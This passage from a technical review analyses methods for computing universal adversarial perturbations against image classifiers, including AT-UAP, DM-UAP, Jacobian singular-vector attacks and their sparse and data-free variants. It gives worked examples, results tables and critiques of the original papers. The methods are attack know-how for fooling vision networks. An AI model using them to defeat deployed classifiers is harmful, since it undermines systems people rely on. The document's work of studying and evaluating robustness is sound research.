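The vector g is the sum of the normalized gradients so far, a form of momentum. Ten steps of length r/10 can't take x* further than r from x, so the images don't have to be projected. A full run has 1,000 iterations, and r is 4 when real photographs are available.

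Two signs in the published formulas contradict the text. The paper subtracts the gradient when it builds g and then subtracts g from the image, which would move the image in the wrong direction, so the steps above use a single minus sign. The other sign applies to the consistency regularizer, a second loss term.

Li and colleagues add this regularizer because the same v should produce similar responses on different images. They scale each perturbed image's score vector to length 1, collect the vectors as the columns of a matrix A, and compute log det(AᵀA). For two images, this equals log(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between their score vectors. It is 0 when the vectors are perpendicular, −1.7 when c is 0.9 and −3.9 when c is 0.99, so lowering it aligns the responses. The perturbation should therefore raise the logit loss and lower the regularizer, but the published formula adds the two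 terms.

The algorithm also solves a simpler problem than the formula describes. The formula's inner minimization includes v, so it would find the copy of each photograph that best resists the current perturbation. The gradients in step 2 leave v out, so with a fixed network and a fixed r, the algorithm alters a given photograph the same way every time. AT-UAP with real photographs therefore amounts to ordinary gradient ascent on a fixed set of slightly altered photographs.

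In the earlier DeepFool example, the linear score f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 is 25 at x = (5, 5). With r = 1, the image moves to x* = (5.6, 5.8), where the score is 30, so v has to lower the score by 30 instead of 25. But the gradient is (3, 4) at both points, so the update of v under the logit loss is the same. Any benefit has to come from the curvature of a real network's scores, which makes the gradient at x* differ from the gradient at x.

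### What the moved images contribute

Li and colleagues explain the benefit in terms of image features. Earlier research distinguished robust features, which people also recognize, from non-robust ones, which predict the label but may not survive a small change. Li and colleagues argue that a perturbation learned from limited data picks up unwanted non-robust features. The moved images contain extra non-robust features that favour the correct label, and a perturbation that overcomes them should consist of sturdier, more dominant patterns.

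They tested whether the direction of the moves matters by replacing the moves with Gaussian noise of the same 2-norm. The table gives fooling rates in percent on the source network, without the regularizer for the moved images.

| Data used to compute v | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, Gaussian noise | 96.3 | 89.1 | 94.5 | 95.4 | 90.5 |
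| Photographs, moved | 96.6 | 90.4 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 90.8 |
| No photographs, Gaussian noise | 56.8 | 24.3 | 30.6 | 27.8 | 19.5 |
| No photographs, moved | 96.3 | 80.1 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 71.3 |

With photographs, the moves add 1.2 points on average, but only 0.3 points on AlexNet and ResNet-152. The results with Gaussian noise are within 0.4 points of those of DF-UAP, which also uses Adam and a loss on the logits, so the optimizer is an unlikely source of the gain.

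The moves matter far more when the algorithm has no photographs. Each image then starts as mid-grey plus random noise and moves towards a randomly chosen label, with r up to 20. The average fooling rate is 87%, compared with 32% for plain Gaussian noise. Here the moves supply information about the classes that the algorithm would otherwise lack, whereas with photographs they guard against accidental features of real images.

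The gain from altering photographs may also be small because the alterations are so small. On the 0 to 255 scale that the paper uses for the budget, an alteration with a 2-norm of 4 changes each colour value by about 0.01 on average. That norm is 3% of the average DeepFool step on CaffeNet, a near-copy of AlexNet. Code for these networks usually rescales the input so that one unit corresponds to about 57 brightness levels, and a 2-norm of 4 on that scale would be a much larger change.

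For the feature explanation, Li and colleagues measured the correlation between the scores for a perturbed image and the scores for the perturbation alone. A high correlation means the perturbation largely determines the output. Averaged over the five networks, it was 0.67 with clean photographs, 0.73 with moved ones and 0.78 once they added the regularizer. On ResNet-152, moving the photographs raised the correlation by only 0.005. These figures show that the perturbations became more dominant, but not that non-robust features are the reason.

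### DM-UAP: one mini-batch

DM-UAP, the dynamic maximin method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, also alters the network. If θ stands for the weights, it looks for

max over v of E[ L( f_θ*(x* + v), y ) ]

where θ* and x* lie close to the original weights and images and make the classification loss without v as small as possible. The distance limits are ρ for the weights and r for the images. For a mini-batch X of 125 images with labels Y, the algorithm works as follows:

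1. Start from the original weights and take ten normalized steps that lower the loss on the clean batch: θ* ← θ* − a ∇_θ L(f_θ*(X), Y) / ‖∇_θ L(f_θ*(X), Y)‖.
2. Keep θ* fixed and take ten steps that move the images to lower the loss L(f_θ*(x*), y) further, within the limit r.
3. Update the perturbation with the gradient at the altered pair: v ← Adam( ∇ᵥ L(f_θ*(x* + v), y), γ ), where γ is the initial learning rate.
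4. Cut off each coordinate of v at −ξ and ξ.

The normalization gives every weight step the same length a, even when the network is already confident about the batch and the gradient is small. With a = ρ/10, ten steps can't move the weights outside the allowed neighbourhood.

In the linear example, the weights are (3, 4) and the constant is −10. The score can stand in for the loss, with ρ = r = 1:

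| Stage | Weights and constant | Image | Score | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 4), −10 | (5, 5) | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| After the weight steps | (3.70, 4.70), −9.86 | (5, 5) | 32.1 | 5.4 |
| After the image steps | (3.70, 4.70), −9.86 | (5.62, 5.79) | 38.1 | 6.4 |

The gradient for v is now (3.70, 4.70) instead of (3, 4), so altering the weights changes the update even when the score is linear. The gradient changes by a multiple of the image, because the score rises fastest when the weights move in the direction of the image. In a real network, the change depends on all 125 images in the batch.

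The neighbourhoods start at zero and grow over the 20 passes, reaching ρ = 1 and r = 32 in the main experiments. If they grow evenly, ρ is 0.25 and r is 8 after five passes. The early updates are therefore close to ordinary gradient ascent with Adam. AT-UAP uses a similar schedule in its version without photographs, but r starts at 14 and reaches its full value of 20 within the first 5% of the run.

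A weight change of length 1 is small. VGG-16 has about 138 million weights, so spreading the change evenly would alter each weight by less than 0.0001. GoogLeNet has roughly a twentieth as many weights, but the default ρ is the same for both networks.

### The ablations with 500 images

Zhang and colleagues varied the parts of DM-UAP using 500 generating images. They tested the order of the inner steps on the source network, for five ImageNet networks:

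| Steps before each update of v | Gradients per batch | Fooling rate compared with no inner steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ten on the weights, then ten on the images | 21 | higher on all five networks |
| Ten on the images, then ten on the weights | 21 | mixed |
| Single steps on weights and images, alternating 20 times | at least 21 | lower on all five networks |

They conclude that the weights should adapt to unaltered images. The results fit this only partly. When the images move first, all ten weight steps use fully moved images. In the alternating version, the early weight steps use images that have barely moved, so it should do better, but it did worse. The alternating version should also be at least as good at finding an easy pair of weights and images, since it adjusts both together. This suggests that a harder opponent doesn't always produce a better perturbation. In the linear example,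 the order makes almost no difference, with a final score of 38.12 either way. The effect of the order must therefore depend on the curvature of real networks or on how their weights adapt to a batch.

Growing neighbourhoods worked clearly better than fixed ones. The fixed version used ρ = 4 and r = 32 from the first batch, and the growing version reached the same values at the end. Neighbourhoods that grow steadily from zero are on average only half as large, so the comparison changes both the schedule and the average size. A fixed run with ρ = 2 and r = 16 would help to separate the two effects.

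Zhang and colleagues tested seven maximum neighbourhood sizes for the weights (ρ, from 1 to 16) and seven for the images (r, from 1 to 100). Altering both weights and images always gave a higher fooling rate than altering only one. The best ρ depended on whether the images were also altered, and the best r on whether the weights were, so tuning the two separately can miss the best combination. Some runs in the schedule and size tests use ρ = 4, while the main experiments use ρ = 1.

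These choices were probably made using the test images. The paper tests on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and mentions no separate images for choosing settings. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *LGV*, a study of attacks on single images, by tuning on a separate subset of training images. But the resulting bias in DM-UAP is probably small. With 50,000 images, the chance error of a fooling rate near 95% is about 0.1 percentage points, so picking the best of seven values could add a few tenths of a point at most. Differences between runs may matter more, since Li and colleagues report standard deviations of up to 0.8 points over five runs of AT-UAP with photographs.

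### More steps or a better optimizer

DM-UAP computes 21 gradients per batch and the basic method computes one, so the extra computation could explain DM-UAP's advantage. But extra gradients alone are not enough, since the alternating version uses at least as many and does worse than the version without inner steps. The inner steps also don't update v, so if the version without them used the same batches and passes, both versions updated v equally often.

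But the ablations don't show that the inner steps are the best use of the computation. With 500 images and batches of 125, v gets only 80 updates in 20 passes. The 21 gradients computed for each update could instead provide 21 ordinary updates. Running the basic method for 420 passes would test this and show how much of the gain at 500 images comes from stopping the basic method too early.

DM-UAP's use of Adam is a problem mainly for comparisons with other methods. Adam can't explain the gain in the ablations, because DM-UAP still uses it when the inner steps are removed. SPGD, the usual baseline, lacks the momentum that Adam includes. In the earlier test on AlexNet and VGG-16 together, which used 500 images, adding momentum to SPGD cut DM-UAP's 33-point lead by 17 points. Much of the lead over plain SPGD may therefore come from the optimizer, at least when there are few images.

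It would also help to add a control like the one Li and colleagues ran, which compared moved images with random noise of equal length. The DM-UAP ablations include no random weight changes of length ρ, so it is unclear whether lowering the loss matters or whether any small change to the weights would be enough.

### Can weight changes stand in for other networks?

Altering the weights is also meant to make the perturbation work on other networks. DM-UAP does transfer better on average than SPGD and SGA, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the altered weights. The test of the order measured fooling rates on the source network. The size tests most likely did too, since they gave rates of about 90%, which DM-UAP's perturbations almost never reach on another network. These ablations support the claim that altered weights help on new images, but they don't show how much altered weights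 help on new architectures.

Gubri and colleagues separated the two effects more directly, though for perturbations made for one image at a time. They attacked a ResNet-50 and measured how often the perturbed images also fooled other ImageNet networks. In one version they added random noise to the weights. In their main method, LGV, they trained the network for a few more passes with a high learning rate, saved the weights four times per pass and used a different saved set at each attack step. The success rates in percent were:

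| Target network | Original weights | Random weight noise | Weights from further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained separately | 45.3 | 60.6 | 95.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 29.6 | 40.5 | 85.5 |
| VGG-19 | 16.6 | 22.7 | 67.8 |
| Inception-V1 | 10.4 | 13.9 | 58.1 |
| Inception-V3 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 25.3 |

Random noise helped by 15 points on another ResNet-50 and by about 1 point on Inception-V3, and only noise within a narrow range of sizes helped. Further training helped on every architecture, so changing only the weights of one network can improve transfer to quite different ones. This is the best evidence for the idea behind DM-UAP. However, the further training was designed to move the weights out of the region where ordinary training had left them, whereas DM-UAP takes ten short steps on a single batch and stays close to the original weights.

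Variety among the weights is also only part of the explanation. Averaging the saved weights into a single network raised the success rate on VGG-19 from 16.6% to 42.4%, about half of the full gain. Gubri and colleagues attribute this to flatness. They argue that the further training reaches weights around which the loss changes slowly, and that attacks computed on such a network work better when the target differs from it. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), which shares its first author with DM-UAP, found that one well-chosen source network can beat a set of weights sampled around a poor one. It infers that a large neighbourhood of weights may not be the deciding factor in transfer.

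Different training runs of one architecture resemble each other more than they resemble another architecture. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 with five ResNet-18 networks and four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Within each group, the networks differed only in their training settings. Perturbations computed for one ResNet-18, separately for each image, lowered the accuracy of the other four by 39 to 56 points. They caused 82% to 91% as many errors on those networks as on the source, but transferred much less well to the transformers. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) draws a similar distinction in theory, arguing that an attacker needs both variation around each source network and several source networks that differ in architecture or training objective. Weight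 changes like DM-UAP's supply only the variation around one network. The bound for substitute networks by Jin and colleagues also covers only a single architecture.

The measurements better fit a narrower explanation. A weight step that lowers the loss on a batch makes the network more confident in the labels of those images, so the perturbation can't rely on the original network's low confidence in them. This should mostly protect against overfitting to the images used to compute the perturbation, and DM-UAP's lead over SPGD is larger with 500 images than with 10,000. However, the 500-image runs also use few updates, which confounds the comparison. Running the weights-only and images-only versions on other networks, with equal numbers of updates, would give clearer evidence than the existing ablations.

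Later work varies the weights or the inputs in other ways. *The Power of Many* (2025) trains a generator of perturbations against a network and periodically resets that network's weights to random values, so that the generator can't specialize to one set of weights. This changes the weights much more than DM-UAP does, and the purpose is to produce training data for more robust networks. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* keeps the weights fixed and varies the inputs, using regions of the perturbation itself in place of photographs. *LymphNode* (2026), which uses a universal perturbation to lock a network against unauthorized use, lists DM-UAP among the recent advances but uses the older data-free method of Mopuri and colleagues. The network's owner needs to disable only that one known network, so the extra images and the effort to make the perturbation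 transfer to other networks would bring little benefit.

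## Singular vectors of layer Jacobians

DM-UAP and most of the other methods described so far optimize a quantity at the network's output, such as a loss or a set of scores. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, instead look for the perturbation that most changes the output of a hidden layer, assuming that a large change there will carry through the remaining layers and change the predicted label. The method needs no labels and reduces the search to a classical matrix problem.

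### The objective for one image and for a batch

Let f(x) be the vector of outputs of the chosen layer for image x. For a small perturbation v,

f(x + v) − f(x) ≈ J(x) v

J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each output of the layer and one column for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes when one pixel value changes. Under this approximation, the strongest perturbation for a single image solves

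maximize ‖J(x)v‖_q, subject to ‖v‖ₚ = 1

The solution is the (p,q)-singular vector of J(x), and the maximum is the corresponding (p,q)-singular value. The p-norm measures the size of the perturbation, and the q-norm measures the size of the change in the layer's output. J(x)v scales linearly with v, so the attacker can solve the problem once and multiply the solution by the budget. The vector −v gives the same objective value as v, although the network may respond differently to the two.

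Because a universal perturbation has to disturb the layer's output for many images at once, Khrulkov and Oseledets maximize the sum of ‖J(xⱼ)v‖_q^q over a batch of images. This sum equals ‖Jv‖_q^q, where J is the matrix made by stacking the images' Jacobians vertically, so the universal problem has the same form as the single-image problem but with a larger matrix.

### Boyd's power method

To find the singular vector, they use an iterative method that Boyd published in 1974. It relies on the function ψᵣ(z) = sign(z)|z|^(r−1), applied to each coordinate separately, and on the exponent p′ that satisfies 1/p + 1/p′ = 1. For a matrix A and a starting vector v, each iteration has three steps:

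1. Compute the change z = Av.
2. Compute d = Aᵀψ_q(z), where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. Up to a constant factor, d is the gradient of ‖Av‖_q^q with respect to v.
3. Replace v by ψ_p′(d), scaled to a p-norm of 1.

With p = q = 2, this is the ordinary power method for the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. Under the largest-pixel norm, p′ is 1 and ψ₁ is the sign function, so step 3 sets each coordinate to +1 or −1, or to 0 where d is zero. The result resembles an SPGD sign step large enough to reach the limit of the budget at once. However, SPGD recomputes its gradient at the perturbed images, while this method always evaluates the Jacobian at the clean images.

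As an example, suppose a layer has a single output, an image has two pixels, and the batch contains two images whose Jacobians are the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). With p = ∞ and q = 2, starting from (1, −1), the method runs as follows:

| v | Av | Stretch ‖Av‖₂ | d = Aᵀ(Av) | Next v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (2, −1) | 2.24 | (5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | 3.16 | (10, 5) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (4, 3) | 5.00 | (15, 10) | (1, 1) |

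The update returns (1, 1) unchanged, so the method stops. This vector also maximizes the stretch. The stretch is a convex function of v, so its maximum over the square of allowed perturbations is reached at a corner, and the only other pair of corners, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), gives a smaller stretch, 2.24.

The ordinary singular vector, with p = q = 2, points along (1, 0.62). Rescaling it so that its largest entry is 1 gives a stretch of only 4.25. It has the largest stretch among vectors of equal Euclidean length, but a limit on the largest pixel change also allows the second coordinate to be 1.

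The stretch never falls from one iteration to the next, because a convex function never lies below its tangent plane and each iteration picks the allowed v with the highest value on that plane. The method can still stop before it reaches the best v. If the rows are (3, 1) and (1, 3), the start (1, −1) gives Av = (2, −2) and d = (4, −4), so v stays at (1, −1) with a stretch of 2.83, half of the 5.66 that (1, 1) gives. *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2020) points out that the general problem is NP-hard for most choices of p and q, so no known efficient algorithm always finds the best vector. Running the power method from several random starts reduces the risk of a poor result.

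### The fast gradient sign method as a special case

Khrulkov and Oseledets observe that their method includes the fast gradient sign method as a special case, in which the batch is a single image and the scalar loss ℓ replaces the layer. The Jacobian then has one row, the gradient of the loss, so the choice of q has no effect. The paper gives the condition on p as p = 1, but the correct value is p = ∞.

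For a gradient of (0.3, −0.5), the max norm (p = ∞) gives v = (1, −1), the sign of the gradient, which raises the linearized loss by 0.8. With p = 1, the best vector is (0, −1), which changes only the pixel with the largest gradient magnitude and raises the linearized loss by 0.5. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, but the fast gradient sign method always chooses the sign that increases the loss. A hidden layer gives no rule for choosing the sign, so an attacker should measure the fooling rates of both v and −v.

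### Products with a matrix too large to store

The stacked Jacobian of a real network is very large. The first pooling layer of VGG-19 has 802,816 outputs, so 64 images give a matrix with about 51 million rows and 150,528 columns, which would take about 30 TB at four bytes per entry. For p = q = ∞, the exact solution is the signs of the row with the largest sum of absolute entries, but the matrix size rules this out too, because finding that row means going through every entry.

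The power method needs only the products Jv and Jᵀu, and automatic differentiation, the standard technique for computing gradients in neural networks, supplies both without forming J:

- For Jᵀu, multiply each output of the layer by the matching entry of u, add up the results and take the gradient of this sum with respect to the image. That takes one forward and one backward pass.
- For Jv, define g(u) as the inner product of Jᵀu and v. This equals the inner product of u and Jv, so g is linear in u and its gradient with respect to u is Jv.

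In the two-image example with v = (1, −1), Aᵀu is (3u₁ + u₂, u₁ + 2u₂), so g(u) = 2u₁ − u₂. The gradient is (2, −1), which matches Av in the table. For the VGG-19 layer, the largest vectors to store have 51 million entries, or about 0.2 GB. Khrulkov and Oseledets got an accurate singular value after a few dozen iterations. They call the procedure the stochastic power method, although they kept the batch fixed throughout a run. Drawing new images between iterations made almost no difference to the fooling rate.

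### What the choice of layer does

Khrulkov and Oseledets computed perturbations for many layers of VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, with p = ∞, q = 10, a budget of 10 and the same 64 images each time. The two VGG networks give the clearest comparison:

| Layer | VGG-16: singular value | VGG-16: fooling rate | VGG-19: singular value | VGG-19: fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling layer after block 2 | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
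| Block 3, first convolution | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, second convolution | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
| Block 3, third convolution | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

In both networks, the layer with the smallest singular value gives the highest fooling rate. On ResNet-50, the first convolution has a singular value of 60 and a fooling rate of 44%, while a layer near the end has a singular value of 139 and a fooling rate of 34%.

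One reason is that singular values from different layers are in different units. If a layer multiplied all its outputs by ten, its singular value would be ten times as large, but the singular vector and its effect on the label would be the same. Khrulkov and Oseledets report that networks with larger singular values tend to be easier to fool. They rank VGG-19 above VGG-16 in both respects, but every singular value in their table is higher for VGG-16. The scaling problem also weakens their proposed defence, which penalizes large Jacobians in the early layers during training. A network could satisfy the penalty by shrinking its early activations and enlarging them later.

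Layers near the input tended to work better than layers near the end. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, found the same tendency across nine networks, for both the original method and a sparse variant. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that these perturbations disrupt edge detection, since they resemble the images that most strongly activate an edge-detecting layer of GoogLeNet. There is also a mathematical reason to expect regular patterns, because a convolution applies the same filter at every position and so turns a wave of stripes into another wave with the same spacing. Tsuzuku (2019), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, started from the fact that the singular vectors of linear convolutional layers are such waves, and found that several networks are sensitive to waves of particular frequencies.

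In the usual implementation of ResNet-50, the layer called "conv1" comes before any nonlinear operation, so its Jacobian is the same for every image and the 64 photographs have no influence on the result. The best of the reported ResNet-50 perturbations, which fooled 44% of the validation images, would therefore require only the first layer's filters to compute.

The search for the best layers used the same 50,000 validation images as the reported fooling rates. This should inflate the rates only slightly, because the chance error with 50,000 images is about 0.2 percentage points and the differences between layers reach 27 points. Kuvshinova and colleagues avoided the overlap by choosing their settings on 5,000 validation images and testing on the rest. The search also adds to the data that the attack needs. Measuring a fooling rate of 60% to within about 1.5 points takes 1,000 unlabelled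 images, so an attacker with only 64 couldn't choose reliably between layers that score 50% and 60%.

### What q does

The exponent q determines how the objective weighs a few large changes against many small ones. Doubling an output's change multiplies its contribution by 2 when q = 1, by 32 when q = 5, and by 1,024 when q = 10.

The choice of q can decide which images a perturbation affects. Suppose four images have the one-row Jacobians (2, −2), (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 1). The vector (1, 1) changes the output by 2 for the last three images and by 0 for the first. The vector (1, −1) changes it by 4 for the first image and by 0 for the others. With q = 1, the sum of the changes raised to the power q is 6 for (1, 1) and 4 for (1, −1), so (1, 1) scores higher. With q = 2, the sums are 12 and 16, so (1, −1) scores higher, and its lead grows as q increases. A few outputs can therefore dominate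 a high-q objective, much as a few images can dominate uncapped cross-entropy.

On the VGG-19 pooling layer, Khrulkov and Oseledets found that the fooling rate rose with q and peaked near 5. Higher values produced clearer edge-like patterns. They originally chose q = 10 to approximate q = ∞, and suggest that 5 did better because it makes the optimization smoother.

Kuvshinova and colleagues report almost the opposite, with higher q giving lower fooling rates on most networks. But for the dense method, that comparison reused the layers that worked best for the sparse attack, whose best q was 1 on every network. When they tuned the layer and q for the dense method, the best q was 5 on four networks, 3 on two, 2 on two and 1 on one. The larger values, 7 and 10, were never best. A value near 5 is therefore still a reasonable first guess for dense perturbations, though the best choice depends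 on the network and the layer.

### Where the linear approximation fails

The Jacobian describes the layer only near the clean image. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), a study of models that predict brain responses to images, writes the next term of the expansion as ½ vᵀHv, where H contains the second derivatives. This term grows with the square of the perturbation's size, while the linear term grows in proportion to it, so a second-order term that is 5% of the linear term at a budget of 1 would be 50% of it at a budget of 10. The paper uses the top singular vectors mainly to probe local sensitivity and warns against reading them as literal predictions of attack strength.

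In most image networks, the error comes mainly from units that switch on or off. Such a unit outputs its input a if a is positive and zero otherwise:

| Input a for the clean image | Change in a caused by v | Change that the Jacobian predicts | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −10 | −10 | −4 |
| −4 | +10 | 0 | +6 |

A budget of 10 is large by this standard. An average DeepFool step on CaffeNet has a 2-norm of about 135, and DeepFool usually has to recompute its linear approximation two or three times to cover even that distance. A perturbation with every pixel at the limit has a 2-norm of about 3,900. One linear approximation can hardly describe the final scores over that distance, but it is more accurate for an early layer, which has fewer switching units before it. This may be another reason early layers work best. The first convolution has no approximation error, although its output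 is the least informative about the label.

The obvious remedy is to maximize the actual change f(x + v) − f(x) by gradient steps. Kuvshinova and colleagues tested such a method, which Co and colleagues had published in 2021, with the layers that suited the sparse attack. On four networks, the best layer for the dense singular vector happened to be the same one, so the comparison there is fairly direct:

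| Network | Dense singular vector | Gradient steps on the actual change |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 34.4% | 19.1% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 13.5% | 11.2% |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 36.4% | 28.4% |
| ViT | 26.0% | 28.1% |

The linear method won on three of the four, so linearization is probably not its main weakness in these layers. The comparison is inconclusive, though, because q was tuned for the singular vector and gradient steps may need more than the 256 images used here.

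Choosing the layer well probably matters more than computing the singular vector more exactly, since the fooling rate on VGG-19 varied from 33% to 60% depending on the layer. The singular value measures only how well v solves the linearized problem for one layer, and the layer table shows that this is loosely related to whether the predicted label changes. Khrulkov and Oseledets tracked convergence through the singular value and did not report the fooling rate after each iteration, which would show how many of the iterations are useful.

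### Sparse singular vectors

Kuvshinova and colleagues add the constraint that v may change at most k positions. Their derivation also explains why the power method works. The q-norm of Jv equals the largest inner product of Jv with a vector y whose q′-norm is 1, where 1/q + 1/q′ = 1. Maximizing ‖Jv‖_q therefore means maximizing yᵀJv over both y and v, and the algorithm alternates between them:

1. For fixed v, the best y is proportional to ψ_q(Jv).
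2. For fixed y, compute d = Jᵀy. Keep the k entries of d with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero.
3. Apply ψ_p′ to the result and rescale it. With p = ∞, the surviving entries become +1 or −1.

Without the truncation in step 2, this is Boyd's method. In the two-image example with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), setting k = 1 and starting from (1, −1) gives (1, 0), with a stretch of 3.16. The next d is (10, 5), so the truncated method keeps the first coordinate again and stops. With one changed pixel, (1, 0) is the best answer, since (0, 1) gives a stretch of 2.24.

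Truncated iteration can fail to converge from a poor starting point, so the algorithm begins with a large k and shrinks it in stages. The published pseudocode recomputes the shrinking factor from the current k at each stage. If k started at ten times the target and was reduced ten times, it would end at 2.2 times the target. The code presumably computes the factor once from the starting value, which would bring k exactly to the target.

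The algorithm can also choose square patches instead of single pixels. In the main experiments, v changes 5% of the pixels, each by up to the full brightness range. Kuvshinova and colleagues computed it from 256 ImageNet validation images. The search over layers, q and patch sizes for nine networks took 765 GPU hours. The table gives fooling rates in percent. The dense method uses its own tuned settings and the usual budget of 10.

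| Network | Sparse, single pixels | Sparse, 4×4 patches | Sparse, 8×8 patches | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 89.1 | 78.5 | 64.8 | 34.3 |
| Inception-V3 | 85.0 | 22.4 | 77.7 | 27.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 89.9 | 94.6 | 83.5 | 50.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 89.5 | 94.8 | 76.8 | 35.9 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 94.0 | 94.4 | 84.1 | 36.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 37.1 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 34.4 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 15.2 | 13.1 | 13.3 | 13.5 |
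| DeiT (transformer) | 43.4 | 22.4 | 15.6 | 31.1 |
| ViT (transformer) | 52.5 | 15.4 | 14.5 | 26.0 |

Kuvshinova and colleagues call the sparse attack significantly superior to dense ones, but its budget allows a much larger 2-norm. Five percent of a 224 by 224 image is 2,509 pixels. Changing one colour value in each of them by 255 units gives a 2-norm of about 12,800, and changing all three gives about 22,000. The dense budget allows at most 3,900. Clipping the perturbed images to the valid pixel range reduces the sparse norms, but a large gap remains. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that even a random vector changes most labels once its 2-norm reaches about 20,000. The comparison therefore needs a baseline that changes randomly placed pixels at the same density and magnitude, but the paper does not include one.

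In a fairer comparison, Kuvshinova and colleagues reduced the number of changed pixels until the sparse attack only matched the dense one. On ResNet-152 this took 0.27% of the pixels, or about 135. The sparse perturbation's 2-norm before clipping is between 3,000 and 5,100, depending on whether one or all three colour values change, which is close to the dense limit of 3,900. The sparse attack is therefore about as efficient as the dense one for its 2-norm on this network, and its higher fooling rates with 5% of the pixels changed come with a much larger change to the image. Its practical advantage is that it leaves over 99% of the pixels untouched.

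For the two transformers, ViT and DeiT, the best sparse perturbations came from the first encoder layer. On ViT, the changed pixels form a nearly regular grid along the borders of the square patches that the network processes, so the attack seems to exploit how the network divides the image. That could explain why single pixels work much better than 4×4 or 8×8 squares, which can't follow these borders closely. The two EfficientNets were the hardest to fool, and their perturbations looked like white noise.

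Isolated extreme pixels are easy to filter out, so Kuvshinova and colleagues applied a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. A 3×3 filter lowered the fooling rate on EfficientNet-B0 from 37% to 17%, but the rate on DenseNet-161 was still 95%. The DenseNet result is hard to explain if the changed pixels are scattered at random, because the median becomes extreme only when at least five of the nine pixels in a window change. At a density of 5%, that happens in about 3 windows out of 100,000. The DenseNet perturbation may be clustered, or the filtering itself may change many labels. Kuvshinova and colleagues also note that a network's owner could estimate suitable limits and clip the unusually large activations that these pixels cause.

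### Using the weights instead of the Jacobian

Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, use ordinary singular vectors without any photographs. They replace the image-dependent Jacobian with the weight matrix of each linear layer, such as a convolution. For each layer k, they compute vₖ, the input direction that the layer stretches most. They then add the perturbation to a placeholder image, such as noise around the average colour, and compute δₖ, the resulting change in the input to layer k. Their method, IntriUAP, uses Adam to maximize the sum of |⟨δₖ, vₖ⟩| over all layers.

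They justify this with a bound. If the nonlinear operations never increase the distance between two inputs, the whole network can stretch a perturbation by at most the product of the maximum stretches of its linear layers. The network may not reach this bound. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first of two coordinates and the next layer doubles the second. Each layer stretches some vector by 2, so the bound is 4, but together they stretch every vector by 2. A perturbation usually can't align with the most sensitive direction of every layer at once, and the sum over layers is a compromise among these directions.

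The compromise works well on VGG networks. With a budget of 10, IntriUAP fooled 93.4% of validation images on VGG-16 and 92.3% on VGG-19, compared with 52% and 60% for the best single layers in the 2017 experiments. We can't attribute the gain to the weights alone, because IntriUAP also combines many layers and uses an iterative optimizer.

Yan and Tian also gave the attack access to only the first part of each network:

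| Network | First 25% | First 50% | First 75% | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.4% | 90.0% | 92.8% | 94.0% |
| VGG-16 | 58.0% | 67.1% | 91.5% | 93.4% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 78.6% | 91.3% | 92.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 40.7% | 56.2% | 59.8% | 60.4% |

Their abstract reports a loss of only 4% with access to half the linear layers, which matches the AlexNet result, but the loss on VGG-16 is 26 points. Early layers alone give a strong attack, but including the middle layers in a combined objective makes it much stronger. This qualifies the 2017 finding, which concerned one layer at a time. The analysis does not cover transformers, whose attention layers multiply activations by each other.

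### The boundary normals of 2016

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already used singular vectors in 2016 to explain why universal perturbations exist, but they worked with the decision boundary instead of a hidden layer. The columns of their matrix N are the boundary normals, which are the DeepFool vectors of many validation images scaled to length 1. For a linear classifier with two labels, all the normals lie on one line, so N has a single nonzero singular value. For CaffeNet, the singular values fell quickly, while those of a matrix of random unit vectors fell slowly. This difference was their evidence that the normals cluster in a small part of the space.

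A random vector of 2-norm 2000 fooled nearly 38% of images when drawn from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors, but only 10% when unrestricted. A random direction in 100 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.1 with any fixed direction, so if the normal to the decision boundary near an image lies entirely in the subspace, the restricted vector moves the image about 200 units along that normal. An unrestricted random vector moves it only about 5 units, and the average distance to the boundary is about 135.

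The 38% comes from a random choice within the subspace, so it is little evidence of how well a singular vector works as an attack. Kamath and colleagues tested the top singular vector itself. They computed an attack direction for each of 64 images, using DeepFool, the loss gradient or the fast gradient sign method. They then scaled each direction to length 1 and stacked them as the rows of a matrix. The top singular vector of this matrix, with p = q = 2, is the universal perturbation. The objective has the same form as that of Khrulkov and Oseledets, but each image contributes one row instead of a whole layer's Jacobian, and the method needs no search over layers.

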